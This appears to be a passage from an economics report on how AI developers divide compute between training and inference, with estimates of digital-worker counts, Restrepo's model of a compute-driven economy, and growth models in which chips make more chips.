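Let W be the number of digital workers and b the number of chips that each one needs. Then

W = sK ÷ b

With Epoch AI's 2025 figures, s is 0.44, K is 1.1 million and W is 7 million, so b is about 0.07. In other words, one H100-equivalent supports about 15 workers. The formula also gives the growth rate of the workforce. If g stands for the continuous growth rate of each quantity,

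growth in W = g(s) + g(K) − g(b)

The inference share can't exceed 100%, so raising it can add to growth only for a limited time, whereas chip production can keep growing for years and the number of chips per worker can keep falling. Raising the share from 44% to 100% would multiply the workforce by 1 ÷ 0.44 = 2.27, taking OpenAI from 7 million digital workers to about 16 million. After that, the workforce would grow only as fast as K ÷ b, the same rate as if the share had stayed at 44%.

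OpenAI's compute has been growing so fast that this gain is worth little time. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, it takes

12 × ln 2.27 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 7 months

for new chips alone to multiply the workforce by 2.27. Suppose that b stays constant and OpenAI starts with 7 million digital workers. It would need 23 months to reach 100 million, the number of knowledge workers in the United States. If it moved all its chips to inference on the first day, it would need 16 months (own arithmetic).

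The time saved is similar at other plausible growth rates. If compute grows threefold a year, the saving is nine months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate the saving is eight months. Memory bandwidth may be a better measure of capacity for agents. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts its growth at 4.1-fold a year, which again gives seven months (own arithmetic).

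A fall in b could make the gain look even smaller. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If b fell that fast, the workforce would grow 2.27-fold in less than four months from this alone (own arithmetic). But part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips, which already raise K, so adding the whole fall to the growth in compute would count that part twice. The calculation also holds only if the workers stay at the same level of ability. If developers switch to larger models, or let them work longer on each task, b falls more slowly and may even rise.

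A falling inference share could slow the growth of the digital workforce for many years. If OpenAI's share halved and its compute quadrupled every year, while b stayed constant, its digital workforce would only double each year (own arithmetic).

The gain from a higher share is also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval is 750 times the lower end. The gain is a factor of 2.27, which covers about one eighth of that range on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI would need almost five years of fourfold annual growth to cover the whole range (own arithmetic). The table compares the ranges of the main inputs. The range for the inference share comes from the spending estimates for OpenAI in 2025, the other ranges are Epoch AI's, and the factors are this report's own arithmetic.

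| Input | Range | Highest value ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips (K) | 0.8–1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75 |
| Inference share (s) | 35–52% | 1.5 |
| Fraction of peak speed | 5–30% | 6 |
| FLOP per token | 100–600 billion | 6 |
| Tokens per working day | 0.24–8 million | 33 |

A better estimate of tokens per working day would therefore most improve the count of today's digital workers. Better data on the inference share would move the median only within a range of about 5.6 to 8.3 million (own arithmetic).

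The factor of 2.27 holds only if the chips used for research run agents as well as the chips already used for inference, and they may not. The figures for mid-2026 imply that Blackwell chips can run about 2.7 times as many agents per unit of peak compute as the rest of the world's AI chips. If a developer ran all its inference on Blackwell and all its research on other chips, moving everything to inference would raise the number of agents only 1.5-fold. If it did the reverse, the number would rise 4.4-fold (own arithmetic). Real fleets presumably fall between these extremes.

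Some estimates of the number of AI copies assume that the whole training cluster switches to inference. *Counting AGIs* quotes a calculation that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel, each producing ten words per second. It then does the same calculation for GPT-5, using the chips that trained it. Under this assumption, the developer needs other chips to train a successor at the same time.

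The comparison with seven months of growth also depends on K growing at the same rate whatever the inference share is. This is realistic over a few months, because developers order chips and data centres well in advance. Over several years, however, selling inference brings in money for more chips, and after full automation the digital workers could help to build them. A higher inference share could then make K grow faster, so the gain could exceed a factor of 2.27.

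Finally, the calculation holds model quality fixed, although quality depends on training. If OpenAI moved all its chips to inference, its 16 million digital workers would keep using the models it had at the time. They could not do tasks beyond those models' abilities, and b could fall further only through better chips or research done elsewhere.

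## Restrepo's model of an economy that runs on compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models output and wages in an economy where compute can do all valuable work. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute, and almost all income goes to the owners of compute. The model does not include training compute.

### How output becomes linear in compute

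The economy in the model consists of a long list of tasks, and either people or chips can do each one. The amount of task i that gets done is

Xᵢ = Lᵢ + Kᵢ ÷ αᵢ

where Lᵢ is the number of people working on the task, Kᵢ is the compute used for it, and αᵢ is the compute needed to match one person. In other words, αᵢ is b, the number of chips per digital worker, for one particular task. Total output Y depends on the amounts of all the tasks. The formula for it can take almost any form, as long as doubling every task doubles output.

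Restrepo assumes that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. Each αᵢ then settles at a fixed value. He also assumes that K grows without limit. For physical work, K stands for compute and energy together, and computers control any machines needed.

A task is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that task also keeps growing or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are energy production, logistics and science. Other tasks are supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely while their amount stays fixed and their price stays bounded. These might include crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and academic economics.

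Suppose only people did some bottleneck task. As compute grew, the economy would produce more of everything else, but people would still do the same amount of this task. The task would become more valuable until it was worth using compute to do it. The economy therefore eventually automates every bottleneck task, even those in which people have a comparative advantage. It may leave supplementary tasks to people because compute is worth more elsewhere.

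If every task is a bottleneck, chips end up working on all of them. A person on task i then contributes as much as αᵢ units of compute, so people and chips can be added together as a single stock. Because doubling every task doubles output, output is proportional to that stock:

Y = A × (K + M)

Here A is the output per unit of compute when the economy divides compute among tasks in the best way. M is the compute needed to replace all human workers if each does the task, of those they can do, that would take the most compute to automate. If people keep some supplementary tasks, their work adds another term, but that term stays bounded as K grows, so it doesn't affect long-run growth.

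In a small example (own arithmetic), ten people can do either of two tasks, and output is √(X₁X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of work done in each task. Matching one person takes 1 unit of compute in the first task and 4 in the second. Without AI, five people do each task, output is 5, and each person earns 0.5. With AI, all ten people move to the second task, where each saves 4 units of compute, so M is 40. Once K is at least 40, output is (K + 40) ÷ 4. Each person adds 1 to output and earns 1, however large K becomes. At K = 1,000, output is 260 and wages total 10, which is 4% of income.

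### Wages and labour's share of income

In a competitive market, people earn what they add to output, which in this model is A times the compute their work saves. Wages stop growing but don't fall to zero, since replacing a worker would take chips away from other work. People who do supplementary work that the economy hasn't automated earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise replacing them would be profitable.

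Total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up an economy without AI and produce more than they were earning. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if both economies need the same scarce resource. In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin add that investors may stop paying for the equipment that makes people productive.

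Labour's share of income is at most M ÷ (K + M), which approaches zero as K grows. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and total compute in the distant future at up to 10⁵⁴. With 8 billion people and compute at that upper limit, labour's share would be less than 10⁻²⁶ (own arithmetic).

Today M is far larger than K. Restrepo puts current compute at 10²¹ FLOP per second, citing an estimate for early 2023, but the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 can do about 2 × 10²². On his brain figures, human labour is still worth 400 to 400,000 times as much compute as those chips provide. If compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it would match human labour in 5 to 11 years (own arithmetic). Brain comparisons are a weak basis for such dates, as the count of OpenAI's digital workers showed.

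Labour's share could take a long time to become negligible, even after compute catches up. Benzell and Fradkin both think it is unlikely to fall below 1% within a century of AGI, partly because people may insist on having humans do certain jobs.

### Training costs nothing in the model

The compute used for all the tasks adds up to K, so none is left for training. The values of αᵢ come from outside the model and require no chips. This can mean either that all compute does productive work (s = 1) or that K counts only the chips left after training. Under the second interpretation, output grows as fast as the total chip stock only if the training share is constant.

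In the model, s = 1 is the best choice after full automation. By then αᵢ has reached its final value, so more training can't reduce it, and a trained model doesn't wear out. Assuming s = 1 is harder to defend for the years before full automation, when reducing αᵢ takes training and research that use the same chips.

Restrepo describes two extreme versions of those years. If compute is scarce, AI takes over each task gradually, once there are enough chips to make it worthwhile, and wages change smoothly. If progress in algorithms is the limit, AI takes over a task as soon as it can do it, and the wages of people who did that task can drop suddenly. In practice, the inference share would influence which happens, because more training would make AI able to do a task sooner but leave fewer chips to do it with.

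### What a training share would change

Suppose a fraction q of the chips does training that has no effect on output. Then

Y = A × ((1 − q)K + M)

The table applies this to the two-task example (own arithmetic).

| Compute K | Output if q = 0 | Output if q = 0.5 | Fall in output | Labour's share if q = 0 | Labour's share if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 22.5 | 36% | 29% | 44% |
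| 1,000 | 260 | 135 | 48% | 4% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 2,510 | 1,260 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

When compute is much larger than M, output falls by almost exactly the fraction q. Wages stay at 1 in every row because they depend on how much compute a worker saves, not on the number of chips. Labour's share of income is higher with training only because total output is lower.

The effect on growth is temporary. When M is negligible, and g again stands for the continuous growth rate of each quantity,

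growth in Y = g(K) + g(1 − q)

The last term is zero as long as q stays constant, whether at 10% or 90%. If q rose from 20% to 60% over ten years, the share of chips left for production would fall from 80% to 40%, which would take about 7 percentage points off annual growth. That would be a large reduction if compute grew 20% a year, but a small one at today's growth rates. After the ten years, growth would return to its old rate, but output would stay at half of what it would otherwise have been (own arithmetic).

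This calculation assumes that training uses compute without raising output. Epoch AI argues that doubling compute more than doubles output, because developers can run twice as many copies and train better models. Suppose training keeps raising A, with training elasticity c. If q is constant and above zero, accumulated training T eventually grows as fast as K, so A grows c times as fast as K and output grows 1 + c times as fast (own derivation). The long-run growth rate still doesn't depend on the exact value of q, but it would be lower without any training. Restrepo's linear result therefore depends on his assumption that αᵢ stops falling.

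### Compute for science

A second version of the model does set compute aside, for scientific work. A constant fraction λ of compute goes to science, which raises a level of technology Z:

Y = Z × A × ((1 − λ)K + M)

In the long run, Z grows at the rate g(K) ÷ β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Each further improvement takes more research, so Z can grow steadily only if the compute used for science grows as fast as Zᵝ. Output then grows at g(K) × (1 + 1/β). If β is 1, doubling compute eventually quadruples output. Improvements in Z add to growth but don't make it explode, because growth in compute limits how fast Z can grow.

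The growth rate is the same for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, but the long-run level of output is proportional to λ^(1/β) × (1 − λ). With β = 1, devoting a quarter of compute to science gives 25% less output than devoting half to it (own arithmetic).

Restrepo also derives the fraction that a planner who cares about present and future consumption would choose in the long run:

λ* = g(K) ÷ (βρ + (1 + β)γ × g(K))

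The planner discounts the future at rate ρ, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With β = 1, ρ = 2% and compute growing 20% a year, λ* is 48% if γ is 1 and 24% if γ is 2 (own arithmetic). The best long-run choice is a constant split, but the size of that split depends heavily on preferences. If science starts behind what the available compute could support, the planner first puts more than λ* of compute into it and then moves compute back to production.

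The AI scientists in the model are already trained, and αᵢ is fixed for their tasks too. This report therefore counts their work as inference unless it is AI research, which means that λ is not the training share.

Science and training also affect wages differently. A higher Z raises wages because it makes both people and chips more productive. Better training would reduce αᵢ, the compute needed to replace a person. If every αᵢ fell by half, each chip would produce twice as much, but each worker would do the work of only half as many chips, so wages would stay the same while output from compute doubled (own derivation).

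### Objections to the model

In *Discussion*, the published reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether compute can be taken as given and ask how much of it developing AGI would require. They argue that returns to extra compute diminish strongly, so AI might need many orders of magnitude more compute to match people at some tasks. If so, training could take up a large and rising share of the chips on the way to full automation, and output would grow more slowly than K.

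They also doubt that compute can keep growing exponentially, since improvements in chips have slowed. Their figures cover ordinary microprocessors and end in 2018, whereas AI compute has more than tripled each year since 2022. Their point about algorithms is more relevant to the inference share. Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, and by the estimate they cite, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. Finding such algorithms takes experiments, and the chips they use count towards q. An economy that used every chip to produce output too early could give up gains much larger than the output it added.

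Thompson and colleagues want future models to explain where compute comes from. Benzell and Fradkin make the related point that long-run growth in this economy depends on how much of its output it reinvests in compute. A higher q could then also slow growth in K.

Other critics doubt that compute can replace people in every bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) considers an economy in which some essential physical tasks stay human. If physical work has a weight of one half in output, labour keeps half of all income and, when the workforce and its productivity are constant, output grows only half as fast as compute. Putting half the chips into training would then reduce output by 29% instead of 50% (own arithmetic).

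In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years. These dates mean little, because the example has only about 500,000 workers and treats a figure for the world's compute as yearly when the paper elsewhere gives it per second.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will remain essential for checking what AI does. Without enough checking, more AI labour could produce work that only looks useful, and output would not rise in proportion to compute. Moving chips from training to inference would then add less output than the linear formula implies, unless more people also checked the results.

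## The argument that training and inference should cost about the same

Restrepo treats the compute needed to match one worker as a fixed number. In practice, developers can lower that number by training a model more, or accept a higher one and train less. Epoch AI has argued that, given this tradeoff, developers would minimize the total compute needed for any amount of AI work by using about as much for training as for inference. The inference share would then stay near one half, however large the AI workforce became.

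### How training can replace inference

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compares several techniques that let a developer reach the same performance with more training compute and less inference compute, or the reverse.

The simplest way to reduce inference compute by using more training compute is to train a smaller model for longer, which is called overtraining. A model with N weights that learns from D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP to train and 2N FLOP per token to run. According to the "Chinchilla" scaling law, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, a given amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per weight. A smaller model can match that model's performance by learning from many more tokens. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated from this law that a developer can cut inference compute to a fifth by using about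 16 times as much training compute.

Pruning makes a model smaller after training. The developer deletes the weights closest to zero, retrains the rest from their starting values, and repeats. Deleting a fifth of the weights in each round leaves about a tenth of them after ten rounds. Each round trains a smaller model than the last, so total training compute rises only 4.5-fold, while inference compute falls tenfold. Villalobos and Atkinson found a tradeoff this favourable only for the largest image models in their data, and they suspect that overfitting explains it.

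Repeated sampling saves training compute instead. A weaker model attempts the same problem k times, and a checker picks out a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts (own arithmetic). Repeated sampling works best where answers are easy to check, as when automatic tests can check a program.

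The table gives the largest exchange Villalobos and Atkinson found for each technique, in orders of magnitude.

| Technique | What it saves | Change in training | Change in inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Inference | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Pruning | Inference | about 1 | about 1 |
| Searching ahead in games | Training | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Training | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | Training | 1 | 1.45 |

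The figure of six orders of magnitude, for tasks where checking an answer takes little compute, comes from extending a curve over twice the range of the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in it. They expect techniques to combine well only if the techniques work in different ways. Overtraining and pruning both shrink the model, so using both gains little, but a developer can overtrain a model and also let it search. They expect combinations to save two or three orders of magnitude on most tasks, and don't expect new techniques of the same kind to extend the trade-off beyond three or four orders of magnitude.

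Their rule of thumb is that a developer can reduce either training or inference compute by one order of magnitude by increasing the other by somewhat more than one. Later authors often drop the "somewhat more". *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), for example, takes the rule to mean that doubling training and halving inference leaves performance unchanged.

### Measurements on reasoning models

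With chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Villalobos and Atkinson couldn't measure the trade-off between training and inference compute for this technique because, in 2023, a model either used it or didn't. Developers have since trained reasoning models to use chains of very different lengths, which makes measurement possible. If the training elasticity c is constant, one more order of magnitude of training compute replaces c orders of magnitude of inference compute.

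*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups published test results by each model's training compute. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude (own arithmetic).

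Smaller models also use less compute per token. If the number of weights grows with the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla law implies, the less-trained models used only 4.6 times as many operations. That makes c about 0.66 (own arithmetic). Even this may be too high, because models with more training compute tend to be newer and benefit from better algorithms.

The tradeoff between training and inference compute also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but that the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. In every period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens.

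Reinforcement learning seems to replace less inference than pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used a chart that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to replace a hundredfold increase in inference, so c is 0.5. For pre-training, Ord uses estimates that a hundredfold increase is worth a thousandfold increase in inference, so c is 1.5. Forethought's rule of thumb, that an order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, gives a c of about 1.4.

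Ord's figures also show how quickly c can change. He supposes that between o1 and its successor o3, OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold, which raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pre-training compute and gave the same gain as tripling inference compute. Measured against total training compute, c was about 13. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI reported for its Grok 4 model, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute 5.5-fold for the same gain, and c is about 0.64 (own arithmetic).

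Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that these slopes are based on a few points from charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. It also cites a smaller experiment in which one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another. Doubling the slope would raise Ord's 0.5 to 1.

Extra inference doesn't always save training. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares ordinary models with models trained on a stronger model's written-out reasoning. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights reached similar accuracy to a reasoning model with 3 billion, using a fifth of the training compute. The reasoning models' answers to these questions were also 10 to 15 times as long. On open-ended questions, their extra compute came much closer to being worthwhile.

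Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied overtraining and repeated sampling together. They fitted scaling laws to 106 models and gave each model the same inference budget, so smaller models got more attempts. The best model was far smaller, and trained on far more tokens, than the Chinchilla-optimal one. They then trained such models and confirmed that these performed better. But all their models had fewer than a billion weights, and they set the training and inference budgets separately, so their results don't give the best split between the two.

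Overall, recent measurements are compatible with c anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5, and outside that range for some tasks.

### From 1 and 100 to 10 and 10

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the observation that a year of OpenAI's inference took roughly as much compute as training one model, an apparent coincidence. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference.

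In its explanation, Epoch AI assumes that c is 1. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it used ten times as much compute for training, it could give users the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute. It would then use 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101, which is the lowest total that gives the same performance.

Villalobos and Atkinson give a more realistic case. If 300 million people each send a model one request a day, at 1,000 tokens per request, the model processes 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 takes about as much compute as running it on 10.5 trillion tokens. With c = 1, total compute would be lowest if training and inference each used the equivalent of 34 trillion tokens, a reduction of 44% (own arithmetic).

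The general rule follows from two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles output, and extra training makes each unit of inference produce more. Output is then

Y = g(T) × I

where g(T) is output per unit of inference compute. Here T is the compute that went into the model, and I is all the inference it does over its life. Moving one small unit of compute to training raises output by the fraction c ÷ T, and the loss of inference lowers it by the fraction 1 ÷ I. At the best split the two are equal, so

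T ÷ I = c

q = c ÷ (1 + c)

s = 1 ÷ (1 + c)

Epoch AI checks the rule with an example in which the developer has 300 units and c is 2, so performance stays the same if training rises by 0.1 orders of magnitude and inference falls by 0.2. If the units are split evenly, this change reduces the total to 283. If 200 go to training and 100 to inference, it increases the total to 315. One cost would be more than ten times the other only if c were below 0.1 or above 10.

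| Basis for c | c | Best inference share s |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 67% |
| Ruiloba Portilla, converted to operations | 0.66 | 60% |
| Epoch AI's simplification | 1 | 50% |
| Forethought, pre-training | 1.4 | 41% |
| Ord, pre-training | 1.5 | 40% |

The shares are this report's own calculation. They stay constant only if c does, which requires g(T) to be proportional to Tᶜ. If c varies, the rule still gives the best split at each level of compute, but that split changes as compute grows. If extra training stops helping, as it eventually does in *GATE*, c falls to zero and the best split gives all compute to inference.

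Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still forecasts that a model's lifetime inference will probably take about as much compute as its training. But Villalobos and Atkinson write that lifetime inference often greatly exceeds training. As evidence, they cite Google, where inference used 60% of machine-learning compute in three sampled weeks between 2019 and 2021. 60% would be the best share if c were 0.67 (own arithmetic).

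Current spending by AI developers is a weak test of the rule because it reveals little about the training of the model in use. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's 40% inference share in 2025 would be ideal if c were 1.5, but the other 60% includes research. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about a quarter as much as its inference, which would be ideal if c were about 0.25 (own arithmetic).

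The rule can also include research, which makes inference more productive too. If one percent more research compute raises output per unit of inference by r percent, the best inference share is 1 ÷ (1 + c + r). If c and r are both 1, that share is a third (own derivation). The argument for an even split therefore applies to all of q only if the elasticities of research and training add up to about 1.

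### The cost of a wrong share

Small departures from the best split reduce output only slightly. With c = 1 and a fixed amount of compute, output is proportional to q × s, so any inference share between 35% and 65% gives at least 91% of the best output. A share of 90% gives only 36%, and a share of 99% gives 4%. The table shows how this depends on c (own arithmetic).

| Inference share s | Output if c = 0.5 | Output if c = 1 | Output if c = 1.5 |
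|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 36% | 46% |
| 40% | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| 50% | 92% | 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 74% | 36% | 15% |
| 99% | 26% | 4% | 0.5% |

A developer that puts 90% of its compute into inference loses a quarter of its output if c is 0.5 and 85% if c is 1.5. An estimate of output that assumes a very high inference share therefore needs good evidence about c, while one that assumes an even split is fairly safe across this range.

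A developer can make up for a poor split between training and inference by using more compute. With c = 1, doubling all compute quadruples output, so a developer at s = 90% needs 1.7 times as much compute to match the output of the best split, and one at 99% needs five times as much. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, they would reach that output about 5 and 16 months late, respectively (own arithmetic).

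### Whether a huge workforce makes training negligible

After full automation, the economy might run billions of copies of one model. A company only has to train the model once, so the training cost per copy would shrink to almost nothing if the training run stayed the same size. But an improvement that lets each copy do 1% more work is worth more when there are more copies, so a larger workforce justifies a larger training run.

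Suppose c is 1 and the economy has 100 units of compute, split evenly between training and inference. Output is 50 × 50 = 2,500. Compute then grows to 10,000 units. If training stays at 50 units and the rest goes to inference, output rises to 497,500. If the split stays even, output rises to 25 million, about 50 times as much (own arithmetic). With the even split, the best training run and the workforce both grow a hundredfold, so training compute per worker stays the same.

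The main difficulty is that training may not stay useful over such a range. Villalobos and Atkinson tested agents that play the board game Hex and search ahead before each move. As the agents approached perfect play, the trade-off disappeared, because more training could not replace the remaining search. Epoch AI's train-once-deploy-many post makes a similar point about language models. If doubling the chips always more than doubled the number of tokens, a token would eventually require less than one operation, which is impossible.

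A workforce that kept doing the same tasks could reach these limits within years. If training's share of compute stays constant, training compute grows as fast as total compute, which would increase a thousandfold in about six years at 3.3-fold annual growth (own arithmetic). Villalobos and Atkinson expect most combinations of techniques to go no further than that. Training can remain worthwhile for longer if it also enables AI to do harder and more valuable work, but the studies of the trade-off don't measure this because they compare equal performance on the same tasks.

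Training will presumably stop improving some tasks before others. The economy-wide c is then an average, weighted by the inference compute each task uses. If half of that compute goes to tasks that training no longer improves, and c is 1 for the rest, the average is 0.5 and the best inference share is 67%. Further training then reduces the inference compute that the other tasks need. If the economy needs all the tasks in roughly fixed proportions, a growing share of the chips goes to the tasks that no longer improve, so the inference share rises gradually (own derivation).

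### Several developers training separate models

The calculation so far has one developer training one model for everybody. Suppose instead that n identical developers divide the world's compute C equally and each trains its own model. Each still does best with T ÷ I = c, so the world's inference share is the same as with one developer. Total output is

n × (qC ÷ n)ᶜ × (sC ÷ n) = qᶜ × s × C¹⁺ᶜ ÷ nᶜ

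so it falls by the factor nᶜ (own derivation). With c = 1, five developers produce a fifth of what one could produce with the same chips, because each model gets only a fifth of the training. With c = 0.5, they produce 45%.

If developers differ in size, their combined output, as a fraction of what a single developer with all the compute could produce, is the sum of their compute shares, each raised to the power 1 + c. With c = 1, one developer with half the compute and five with a tenth each would together produce 30% of the single-developer output (own arithmetic). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If developers of that size held all the compute, they would together produce only 10 to 15% of the single-developer output at c = 1.

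The number of models will probably keep rising. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. These counts aren't values of n, because many of the models will be successive ones from the same developer. But a developer that trains each new model from scratch also repeats work. Growth models in which training compute accumulates assume that none of it is lost when a new AI model replaces an old one.

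The factor nᶜ exaggerates the loss from competition in some ways. Developers copy each other's methods and train on the outputs of each other's models, and a specialised model may be better at its own tasks than a general one. A single developer could also restrict supply to charge more.

Copying between developers can also raise the inference share. Suppose c is 1 for the group, but half of the benefit of each developer's training goes to its competitors. Each developer then acts as if c were 0.5 and spends 67% of its compute on inference. The group gets 11% less output than if every developer chose 50% (own derivation).

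### When the two costs could differ

Epoch AI thinks that if its conclusion fails, the most likely reason is that developers have run out of known ways to trade training compute against inference compute. Suppose a developer starts with 1 unit of training and 10,000 of inference, and can only increase training tenfold in exchange for a tenfold cut in inference. It ends up with 10 and 1,000, so inference is still 99% of the total (own arithmetic).

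Developers already overtrain models heavily. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the number of weights in new models, relative to the Chinchilla optimum, falls by about 42% a year. It is unclear how much further developers can go. He cites an estimate by de Vries that models can't usefully shrink below about 30% of the optimal size. But he also cites experiments by Sardana and colleagues in which training on up to 10,000 tokens per weight, 500 times the usual ratio, still did no harm.

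Chips that run agents often wait for data from memory, so an operation may cost more in inference than in training. The rule then applies to spending rather than the number of operations. If c is 1 and an inference operation costs twice as much as a training operation, the developer should still spend half its money on inference, but inference will make up only a third of all operations (own derivation). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents has grown faster than ordinary compute capacity, so this cost gap may be narrowing.

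Falling compute prices instead raise inference's share of operations, because inference happens after training. If a model does its work an average of a year after training, and compute is a third cheaper by then, equal spending buys 1.5 times as many operations for inference as for training, or 60% of the total (own arithmetic). Better models also need less inference for the same result. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with an OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with a newer one that December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. A developer that expects such a fall has less reason to train today's model for years of use.

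Finally, developers have to choose the size of a training run before they know how much people will use the model. Suppose c is 1 and a developer plans to use 10 units of compute for training and 10 for inference. If demand is ten times as high as expected, inference takes 100 units, or 91% of the total, and the developer uses 74% more compute than if it had predicted demand correctly. If demand is a tenth of what it expected, inference is only 9% of the total, and the developer again uses 74% more than necessary (own arithmetic). When demand is higher than expected, the developer can still train a better model to save on later inference, but it can't recover the compute it spent training a model that few people use.

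## A model economy that keeps the training share fixed

The argument for an even split assumes a given amount of compute that is divided once. After full automation, AIs would also make the chips, so how an economy divides its compute would affect how much it has later. The toy economy in Epoch AI's train-once-deploy-many post of March 2025 keeps the training share q fixed, and the choice of q affects how quickly growth accelerates. Once further training stops helping, keeping the share fixed slows growth permanently.

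### How chips make more chips

In the model, AIs do all the work of making chips, and the economy produces nothing else. It reinvests all its output, and chips never wear out. Epoch AI describes growth with two equations:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × Tᶜ

dT/dt = q × K

The first equation gives the number of new chips per unit of time, which is the number of chips doing inference multiplied by what each can make. Each chip's productivity, Tᶜ, rises with training. The second equation adds each period's training to the total so far.

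If both inference compute and accumulated training double, output rises by a factor of 2¹⁺ᶜ, which is 4 when c is 1. Epoch AI compares this with ordinary research, which already gives human economies increasing returns, because twice as many people can make twice as many goods with existing technology and also do more research. AI adds a second source of increasing returns, because one training run improves every copy of the model. The trade-off between training and inference only needs to hold while the ratio of T to I stays within fixed limits.

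Growth accelerates because a larger stock of chips does more training, and better-trained AIs make chips faster. The growth rate of K is (1 − q) × Tᶜ, so it rises as long as T does. T is a running total, so it falls behind K when growth speeds up. In the long run K rises in proportion to T¹⁺ᶜ, and with c = 1 each doubling of the chip stock multiplies the growth rate by 1.41 (own derivation). Epoch AI's informal explanation slightly overstates the effect because it assumes that T doubles whenever K doubles, which would multiply the growth rate by 2ᶜ, or 2 when c = 1.

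Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a general test for whether such an acceleration sustains itself. The test asks by what percentage the additions to each stock rise when each of the stocks rises by one percent. It puts the answers in a matrix and calculates the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a number that measures the combined strength of all the feedback. Growth accelerates if this number is greater than 1. For the chip economy it is

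(1 + √(1 + 4c)) ÷ 2

which is greater than 1 for any positive c, and 1.62 when c is 1 (own calculation). The share q doesn't appear in it, so growth accelerates at any share except the two extremes. With q = 0 the AIs never improve and growth is merely exponential, and with q = 1 nobody makes any chips.

### How the share affects the speed

Epoch AI plots one example, with c = 1, q = ½, and K and T both starting at 1. At the start, a chip doing inference makes one new chip per unit of time. The whole starting stock would double accumulated training in one unit of time if it did only training. If a chip took a year to make another, one unit would be a year.

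The effect of other values of q can be calculated exactly when c is 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the number of chips the economy adds for each unit of training:

dK/dT = T × (1 − q) ÷ q

Starting from K = T = 1, this adds up to

K = 1 + (1 − q) × (T² − 1) ÷ 2q

and putting this K into the second equation gives

dT/dt = ((1 − q) × T² + 3q − 1) ÷ 2

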